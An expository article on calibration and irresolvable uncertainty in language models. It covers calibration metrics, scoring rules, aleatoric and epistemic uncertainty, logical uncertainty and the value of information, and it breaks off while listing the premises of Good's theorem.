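# Calibrated uncertainty in language models: knowing when further reasoning cannot resolve doubt

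## Confidence, calibration and reasoning in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Researchers who study calibrated uncertainty ask whether a model's answers are as uncertain as the question warrants, including when further reasoning cannot resolve the question.

Suppose a user asks a model what seven tickets cost at £12 each. A good reply says £84 without hedging. If the user leaves out the price, no calculation can supply it, so a good reply asks for it or gives the cost as seven times the price. If the user asks who will win next year's general election, polls and past results are relevant, and a bare "I don't know" would ignore them. A good reply gives each party a probability, with reasons, and doesn't imply that further analysis could determine the winner.

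The last two questions involve irresolvable doubt, which is doubt that the reasoner cannot remove by any step available to it. Whether doubt is irresolvable therefore depends on the available steps. For example, a model can clear up the ticket price if it can ask the user a short question, but not if it must reply at once. The common labels for the sources of doubt are aleatoric uncertainty (chance, noise and ambiguity) and epistemic uncertainty (what the reasoner does not know).

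### Calibration and how to measure it

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, however that probability is obtained. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident by 20 points, and if 90 are correct, it is underconfident by 10.

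A single answer cannot show either fault. A calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, so one such error is no evidence of miscalibration. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and a model can be well calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on arithmetic.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

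ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 300 answers given at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, are added to the 100 answers above. The new answers form a second bin with no gap. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and holds a quarter of all the answers, so the ECE is a quarter of 0.20, or 0.05. One known weakness of ECE is that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Another is that research groups draw their bins differently, some with equal widths and some with equal numbers of answers.

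A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers, an older design with five layers and a newer one with 110. The larger network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, unlike the smaller network's.

### Scoring rules, and why calibration is not enough

Scoring forecasts individually reveals a more serious gap in ECE. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The 100 answers at 80% confidence, with 60 right, score (60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.28. At a stated 60%, the same answers would have scored 0.24.

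A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than her real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, develop the general theory, but for the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster reports p, her expected score is

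q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The squared term is zero only when p equals q, so only an honest report minimizes her expected penalty. This is not true if the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. With a 70% chance of being right, she would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. That rule is improper, and training a model on it would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

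In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event occurred when that probability was given. Despite its name, it measures error, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the overall base rate, and it grows as the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

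Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. A second can sort the days into two equal groups, one with rain on 10% of days and the other with rain on 50%, and forecasts those percentages. A third can sort the days the same way but rounds the forecasts to 0% for the drier group and 100% for the wetter one.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
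|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who always says 30% and the one who says 10% or 50% are both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the second knows more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery similarly note that forecasts from long-run averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning concentration on particular outcomes. The forecaster who rounds to 0% and 100% knows as much as the second forecaster, who scores 0.17, but does worse than the first, who knows only the base rate.

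Poor reliability and poor resolution call for different remedies. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, one can in principle always correct reliability statistically, by replacing each stated probability with how often the event has happened when that probability was given. Such a correction does not improve resolution, which requires better information or better use of it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves, for proper scores in general, that a better-informed forecaster, in a defined sense, has higher resolution.

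A low ECE does not show that a model knows as much as anyone could, and neither does a Brier score of 0.17 taken alone. A forecaster with satellite images might be able to separate the days with a 50% forecast of rain into wet and dry ones, or it might be impossible for anyone to do so. The model's score is the same in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing something about the source of the doubt.

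### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get confidence figures from language models in four main ways.

- **Token probabilities.** The output distribution already contains a probability for every token of the answer, and researchers combine these into one figure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an average that does not penalise an answer for its length.
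- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number and the model writes one, as it would write any other text. Alternatively a second model grades the hedging in the answer, words such as "probably" or "might".
- **Agreement among samples.** Researchers put the same question to the model repeatedly and take the share of replies that match; *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 as a typical number. Semantic entropy is a refinement that groups replies by meaning.
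- **Probes of internal activations.** A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts from the numbers inside the network whether the answer will be right. It needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer.

Different measures of confidence can disagree widely about the same answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with a probe on two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using four sets of factual questions. They trained the probe on only one of the sets, TriviaQA. On EntityQuestions, a set the probe was not trained on, Qwen3-14B answered 26.7% of questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and a Brier score of 0.455, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and a Brier score of 0.097. Giving every answer 27% confidence would have produced a Brier score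 of about 0.20, which is much better than stated confidence and much worse than the probe.

The model's stated confidence still carried information about which answers were likely to be right. Researchers measure this ranking ability separately from calibration with the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On EntityQuestions, stated confidence reached 0.812 and the probe 0.913. The stated figures were roughly like those of the forecaster who rounds to 0% and 100%, in that they helped rank the answers but were misleading as probabilities.

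The probe only weakly separated right from wrong among several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65 on each model. It mostly detects whether the model can answer the question. When Xi and colleagues moved the probe from factual questions to mathematics, its ranking carried over, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

The token probabilities a model assigns to an answer can change greatly with the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, holding each answer fixed while changing the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The score also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.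 In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, the choice of context clearly reversed whether token scores or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Any claim that one confidence measure is better than another therefore needs to specify exactly how each was obtained.

A model's stated confidence may also not reflect the evidence at all. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that it reflects a learned style of communication. Xi and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit or withhold an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

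### An early finding

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

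The researchers then had each model propose an answer, read it back and label it true or false, and they used the probability it put on "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and stayed near 50%. Adding examples made them reasonably calibrated, and showing the model several of its own attempts at the question helped further. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* adapts the method to incomplete information by having the model judge whether the facts supplied so far are enough to make the answer the only correct one. The question about tickets with no price requires this judgment.

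Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the target. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the predictions still had some ability to distinguish questions the models would get right from those they would get wrong, but they were poorly calibrated, mostly underconfident. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Brier score was 0.431, worse than always predicting 50%. It fell to 0.108 when the training data included LAMBADA.

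Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply when the researchers replaced one option in the multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing 20 worked examples. So a model could be good at comparing options and still do badly when it had to reject them all. Training on human preferences left the models looking badly miscalibrated, but flattening all their output probabilities by the same factor largely repaired this on three tests. The study's title is a fair summary of the results for familiar question formats in 2022. The study gives weaker support for claims about unfamiliar tasks, and it included no reasoning models.

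### Reasoning models, thinking budgets and abstention

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the text between the question and the final answer. This training normally uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to reward. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 among the models that reason better by using more computation when answering.

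The thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may use for its chain of thought. A developer can set a hard cap or choose an effort level, such as low or high, which influences the length without fixing it. Experimenters sometimes cut the chain off after a set number of tokens and make the model answer from its reasoning so far, or they block the end of the chain and insert a word like "Wait" so that the model continues. A model may finish well below its cap, so a study of longer reasoning has to report how many tokens the model used as well as how many it was allowed.

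Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, whether by writing "I don't know", naming what is missing or asking for clarification. For example, a model abstains when it asks for a missing ticket price. Giving one party a 55% chance of winning an election is not abstention, because it is a definite forecast that can be scored later. A count of abstentions should also exclude policy refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a weapon, because they are not caused by doubt.

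Whether a model should abstain depends on both its confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering at confidence p then scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above c/(1 + c). If the penalty is 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If there is no penalty, it should always guess. Xi and colleagues point out that the common recipe for training reasoning models has no penalty, since the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so an abstention scores the same as an error and a lucky guess gets full marks.

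### Recognising doubt, keeping it and stopping

A model needs three abilities to handle a doubt it cannot resolve well, and it may have one without the others. One is recognising the doubt, such as when a price is missing or an election has not happened yet. A model that assumes a price of £12 and answers "£84" to the question with no price has failed to recognise the doubt.

A model also has to maintain its uncertainty while it reasons. For example, a chain of thought might flag the missing price in its second line, try £12 "for illustration", work through several hundred tokens of arithmetic and end by giving £84 at 95% confidence. A test that scores only final answers would count this as a failure to detect the missing price, even though the model flagged it early on. Testing for this ability therefore requires measuring the model's confidence at several points along the chain.

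A model also has to stop when further reasoning no longer helps. It could hold a sensible 55% forecast for an election throughout its reasoning and still run forty more searches for polls that barely move the figure. Its calibration would be excellent, but it would have wasted tokens and searches after its forecast had settled, and neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor the Brier score measures that waste.

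## What makes a doubt irresolvable

Uncertainty is usually divided into an aleatoric part, which comes from chance and which nobody could reduce, and an epistemic part, which comes from ignorance and which better information would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking how a coin will land and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means, where the possible answers to both questions are "head" and "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% on both questions. A dictionary would remove their doubt about the word but not about the coin.

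Engineers used these terms in risk analysis before machine-learning researchers widely adopted them around 2017. A US National Academies review of earthquake hazard methods contains much the same definitions. The distinction is now standard for language models too. Yang and colleagues also use a fair coin as their example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no extra context or training data would improve on a forecast of 50%.

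### The entropy formula

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain. With two possible outcomes it reaches its maximum of one bit when each has a 50% chance. If Y is the outcome and J is a hidden state of the world that may affect it, the standard formula is

H(Y) = E[H(Y | J)] + I(J; Y)

total uncertainty = aleatoric part + epistemic part

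The aleatoric part is the expected entropy of the outcome Y given the hidden state J, which is the uncertainty about Y that would remain, on average, after learning J. The epistemic part is the mutual information between J and Y, which is how much learning J would reduce that uncertainty on average. Both are conditional on the data the forecaster already has.

Suppose someone draws a coin from a box and is about to toss it. The box might hold fair coins. It might hold biased coins that land on one side 90% of the time, half of them favouring heads and half tails. Or it might hold trick coins, half two-headed and half two-tailed.

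| Box | Chance of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Biased coins | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trick coins | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right forecast for the first toss is 50% whichever box the coin came from, but the boxes differ in how much a practice toss would reduce the uncertainty. One toss of a trick coin removes all uncertainty about later tosses, while tossing a fair coin removes none. With a biased coin, one practice toss cuts the epistemic part from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. Further tosses bring it towards zero, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.47 bits.

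### Does "epistemic" mean "reducible"?

The coins make it natural to define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and many researchers do. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, traces the most-cited version to a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, who wrote of "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The reasoning behind the definition has four steps:

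1. Someone who knew the hidden state would have only the aleatoric part left.
2. The epistemic part therefore comes entirely from not knowing the hidden state.
3. Data carry information about the hidden state, and enough data will reveal it.
4. Enough data will therefore remove the epistemic part.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the formula, but step 3 is an assumption about where the data come from. Young constructs a case where that assumption is false.

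His construction is abstract, but a machine with two buttons has the same structure. The left button lights a red or green lamp at random. The right button always lights the same colour, which the factory chose by tossing a coin. The owner has a long record of presses, all of the left button, and wants to know which colour the right button gives.

The hidden state is the factory's choice. Anyone who knew it could answer with certainty, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is zero and the epistemic part is one bit. The epistemic part stays at one bit however many presses of the left button are recorded, but a single press of the right button reduces it to zero.

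Young proves from this case that no classification can satisfy both the standard measure and the standard definition. All the doubt about the right button is epistemic according to the standard measure, mutual information. But epistemic doubt is defined as doubt that more data can reduce, and more of the usual data never reduces this doubt. The definition would therefore make it aleatoric, yet the measure puts the aleatoric part at zero.

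The strict contradiction arises only if the ordinary data contain no presses of the right button. If even a small share were of that button, enough data would remove the doubt. But Young shows that the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one press in a million is of the right button, a record of a thousand presses is almost useless for this question. Having too little data to remove the doubt is therefore much more common than the strict contradiction.

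Young concludes that reducibility belongs to a pair: the uncertainty and the available ways of acquiring data. He replaces the two-way division with three categories:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even for someone who knows the hidden state.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** goes away with more data of the same kind.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** goes away only with data from a different source, such as the right button.

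If a system reports only one figure for epistemic uncertainty, its user therefore can't tell whether to collect more data or different data. Calibration tests don't help, because a forecaster who always gives red a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated across many such machines, even though pressing each machine once would have settled every case.

One could object that few researchers take the definition literally, and that most would say they mean uncertainty that some data could reduce in principle. Young agrees that this version avoids the contradiction, but points out that it already makes reducibility depend on which data are allowed. He adds that common practice follows the literal version. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the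 dataset grows.

The reply works well against those practices, but it doesn't show that the underlying idea of epistemic uncertainty is confused. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, had already argued that reducibility is relative to the person building the model. They call uncertainty epistemic if that person sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. Young credits them and others with the idea, and claims only the proof and the mathematics built on it.

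### An observation can raise the epistemic part

An observation can create epistemic uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty is not simply the uncertainty that data reduce. Young gives a short example. Two fair coins, A and B, lie under separate cups, and the question is whether B shows heads. The hidden state is A. Before any observation, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric because the coins are independent and knowing A would not help predict B.

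Now a sensor reports whether the two coins match. B is still 50% likely to be heads, so the total uncertainty is still one bit. But anyone who looked at A could now work out B, so that bit has changed from aleatoric to epistemic.

An observation can't raise total entropy on average, so if the epistemic part is expected to rise, the aleatoric part must be expected to fall by at least as much. In the coin example the two changes cancel exactly. The sensor left total uncertainty about B unchanged, but it made looking under the other cup worthwhile.

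Ordinary data can have the same effect gradually. In one of Young's simulations, the hidden state changes the scale of a function only outside the range the samples cover. As the dataset grew from 2 to 32 points, the epistemic part for a query outside that range rose by about a quarter. It was small throughout, but under the standard definition it should have fallen. So a fall in the epistemic part is not a reliable general test of whether evidence is helping.

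### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows this with a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, as with the box of trick coins: either the outcome is certain to be 1 or it is certain to be 0. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would call this learner's uncertainty maximal. Those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain would call it close to minimal, since there are only two. A third group measures it by distance from the training examples, so their answer depends on how much similar data the learner has seen.

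Authors also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. If a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data she collects. Some call this error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curved line could.

Work on language models has given "epistemic" and "aleatoric" further meanings. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, criticise a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues for labelling ambiguity in a question aleatoric, and so supposedly irreducible, while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applies "epistemic" to wrong answers that a model asserts confidently and "aleatoric" to wrong answers that it hedges. On that usage, a hedged wrong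 answer about a date the model never learned is an aleatoric error, although chance did not cause it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, warns that the usual definitions may seem backwards to its readers, who tend to think about how uncertainty shrinks as they collect more data with the same experiment.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the expected entropy in the formula above. These can all differ. With limited data, the formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be far off. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from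 the decision someone has to make and the consequences of getting it wrong.

Kirchhof and colleagues' other argument concerns chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The conversation so far doesn't determine a single answer, so if it is held fixed, the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. If it decides not to ask, the uncertainty is aleatoric again. The label changes twice while the question and the release dates stay the same. Such questions are common. A study they cite found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

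The authors recommend research on detecting what a user has left out, asking good follow-up questions and explaining in words why a model is unsure. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also finds the two-way division too crude for language models. It sorts uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens. This should help an engineer find out why a model's answers vary. It is less useful for deciding what to do about a doubt, since one unclear prompt may require asking the user a question while another may need only a more careful reading.

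### The case for keeping the division

The best defence of the division between aleatoric and epistemic doubt is that it is precise once someone has fixed a model and a task. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die. Its roll is random in a model that omits how the die is thrown, but predictable in principle in a model that includes every detail of its motion. Within either model, it is clear which doubts are aleatoric.

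The same applies to the choice of measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when the researcher adds another. More examples with only the original measurement would not have removed the overlap. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, also accepts that new measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. On this view, "irreducible" means "irreducible with these measurements and this family of models". Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms are useful for choosing training examples, and ask authors who use them to say exactly what they mean.

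Haußmann and colleagues note one limit to treating everything as relative to a model. In standard quantum mechanics, the timing of a radioactive atom's decay is random as a matter of physical law, so no more detailed model would predict it. Even so, the probability a forecaster assigns to the decay need not differ in kind from other probabilities. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that a probability always represents a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from chance or from missing knowledge. One can accept this and still distinguish chance from missing knowledge, as long as the distinction applies to the causes of doubt and not to the probabilities.

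Specifying the model and the task does not fully answer Young, because the two-button machine has a definite model and a definite question and still produces the contradiction. One also has to specify the ways of gathering data. Haußmann and colleagues come close to this when they discuss a model applied outside its training conditions. They class the resulting doubt as epistemic, but add that more data from the training conditions will not remove it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. Under this definition, the dispute is mostly about whether to keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". A chatbot's ways of gathering data change from one message to the next, so a list of them is more useful than either term.

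A fixed model also leaves out doubt about the model itself. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a third kind, ontological uncertainty, or doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories. For example, the right button's colour might depend on the time of day. An owner who assumes a single colour would press it once and wrongly conclude that the doubt was resolved.

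### Sorting doubts by what would remove them

The alternative is to sort doubts directly by the step that would remove them.

| What would remove the doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| More thinking | The product of two twelve-digit numbers |
| A question to the user | Which of two colleagues called Sam an email is for |
| A search | The result of yesterday's match |
| An experiment or observation | Whether a new glue holds on wet wood |
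| Waiting | The winner of next year's election |
| Nothing known | What Socrates ate on his tenth birthday |

Whether a doubt is irresolvable depends on which of these steps the reasoner can take, as with the missing ticket price. Many doubts also have several parts. Searching for polls removes some of the doubt about an election, but only waiting for the result removes the rest.

#### A covered coin and a digit of pi

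*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical computer that runs a known program but whose output nobody has seen. The output might depend on a coin already tossed out of sight, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. A person who hasn't seen the coin or worked out the digit could reasonably put the probability of heads, or of an odd digit, at 50%.

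When a coin has been tossed and covered, the outcome is fixed, but the right forecast for someone who hasn't seen it is still 50%. More reasoning can't improve that forecast. Before the toss, the only option was to wait, but now looking at the coin would settle the question. A language model can't look for itself, but it may be able to ask someone who can.

Finding the digit of pi requires no new observation, because its value follows from the definition of pi. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines this kind of doubt, called logical uncertainty, as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it. If one statement implies another, a coherent reasoner must give the implied statement at least as high a probability. A true statement about a digit of pi follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of it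 as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would have no aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty about the digit.

Real reasoners have limited time and need a probability to use before they finish calculating. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) explain in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that such a probability describes doubt about a sentence whose truth nobody has yet calculated, not a random variable. The later paper *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm for assigning these probabilities. It treats each one as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently should make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a given late digit being 7.

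"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as impractical. The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. It also doesn't choose what to think about, so it offers no rule for when to stop. For a digit of pi, when to stop depends on how far out the digit is. An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit quickly, so a model that can run code should calculate it. No known method could reach the digit in position 10^100 in any realistic time, so the sensible response is to assign 10% to each possible digit and stop reasoning.

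#### An undecidable statement

Some mathematical statements are out of reach for a different reason. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor disprove it, so more deduction from those axioms can't settle it. Additional axioms could, but mathematicians disagree about which to accept. A model can still be very confident that the hypothesis is undecidable from the standard axioms, and a good reply would explain this.

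An unfamiliar statement is harder, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. Someone who has spent a year looking for a proof often can't tell whether none exists or it is just hard to find. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' requirements for good reasoning is that nobody should hold extreme beliefs about a mathematical claim without a basis in proof. A reasoner who follows that rule will always have some doubt about an undecidable statement.

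#### A missing premise and an ambiguous question

A user who leaves out the ticket price may not know it either, but the model might find it on the venue's website. The model can therefore get some missing premises either by asking the user or by searching.

When a question is ambiguous, a search may not resolve the doubt. If a user asks when the Harry Potter film was released, a search can find the date in every country, but not which country the user meant. The model could ask, or it could list the main dates by country, which may give the user everything she needs even if her meaning stays uncertain.

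#### An unsolved research problem

A statement that nothing is known about an unsolved problem is true only as of a certain date, and evidence can accumulate before anyone finds a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. This did not prove the conjecture, but Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in it.

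Mathematicians solve open problems, and AI systems now solve some too. If a proof appeared after a model's training text ends, the model may still describe the problem as open. Before calling a problem unsolved, a model with a search tool should check its current status, and one without should give the date of its information. A capable model may also have some chance of solving the problem itself, so it shouldn't assume that reasoning about an open problem is useless. For most famous problems the chance is small, but it changes as models improve.

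#### A contested moral question

Whether it is wrong to kill animals for food is partly a factual question. Experiments can provide evidence about whether fish feel pain, and a search can find the results. Thinking can also help, for example by showing that someone's view of fish conflicts with her view of dogs. But people who agree on the facts and know the main arguments can still disagree about whether the killing is wrong.

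Philosophers also disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. If they do, this question resembles an unsolved problem with no agreed method of proof. If they don't, nothing the model does could reveal one, and it's unclear what a 70% chance of being right would mean. Either way, there is no agreed answer to score the model's confidence against. A model can still give calibrated answers to the factual parts, such as whether fish feel pain, and describe the moral disagreement without attaching a percentage to it.

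## When more thinking or more evidence is worth its cost

A step that would reduce doubt may not be worth taking. Decision theorists judge evidence by its value of information, the expected gain in decision quality from having it, before subtracting the effort or expense of getting it. By this measure, evidence that cannot change the decision has no value.

Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. If the reasoner assigns probability p to "open", answering "open" scores 2p − 1 on average and answering "closed" scores 1 − 2p. Before answering, the reasoner can read a post on a travel forum.

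| Case | Credence in "open" | Post is right | Credence after reading | Score without post | Score with post | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.5 | 80% of the time | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (b) | 0.5 | 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) | 0.9 | 60% of the time | 0.93 or 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In case (a), the reasoner follows the post and is right 80% of the time, for an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In case (b), the post is no better than a coin toss, so the reasoner's credence doesn't change.

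The post in case (c) will change the reasoner's credence but not its best answer, so the reasoner could have skipped it. The post will read "open" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and credence in "open" then rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.93. Otherwise it will read "closed", and that credence falls to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.86. The best answer is "open" in both cases. Starting from a credence of 0.9, a single post could change the answer only if it were right more than 90% of the time. A post that was right 95% of the time would be worth 0.1.

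The value also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer lost 8 points, the reasoner should answer only if her credence were above 8/9, or about 0.89. She would then abstain after reading "closed", and the 60% post would be worth 0.12. If the user instead scored the stated probability with the Brier score, the same post would improve the expected score from 0.090 to 0.089.

### Why waiting can pay when credence is not expected to move

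Before reading the post in case (c), the reasoner knows that her credence will change, but on average she expects it to stay at 0.9. This is the martingale property, and it follows from the law of total expectation. Let H be the statement in doubt and let e range over the possible results of looking at the evidence. Then

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The left side is the average future credence, weighted by each result's probability, and the right side is the present credence. In case (c) the sum is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.857 = 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90. A reasoner who can predict that her credence will rise should raise it now. The Martingale Score, a recent measure for language models, tests whether a model's confidence violates this rule during reasoning.

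The average covers both possible truths. In case (a), expected credence in "open" after reading is 0.68 if the museum is open and 0.32 if it is closed, which averages to 0.5. A forum discussion of *the principle of predicted improvement* on LessWrong describes this as a drift toward the truth. The reasoner can expect this drift without knowing its direction.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if expected credence doesn't move. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) explains this with a comparison to finance. A share price can be a martingale while an option to buy the share still has value, because the holder uses the option if the price rises and lets it lapse if the price falls.

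The museum question works the same way. The best available score at credence p is the absolute value of 2p − 1, which graphs as a V with its lowest point at 0.5. In case (a), credence starts at 0.5, so the post raises the score whichever way it moves credence. In case (c), both possible credences lie on the same arm of the V, so the gain from one cancels the loss from the other on average.

### Good's theorem and its exceptions

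In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey wrote another in a note that stayed unpublished for decades.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Someone who decides now must pick one act to cover every possible result of the evidence. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result:

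max over acts of Σ P(e) × U(act | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × (max over acts of U(act | e))

Here U(act | e) is the expected utility of an act given result e. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because a person who has seen the evidence can still choose the act she would have chosen without it. It is larger whenever some possible result would make a different act better.

The proof relies on several premises:

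1. The evidence costs nothing.
2. The reasoner updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best act.
3. Her probabilities are precise numbers.
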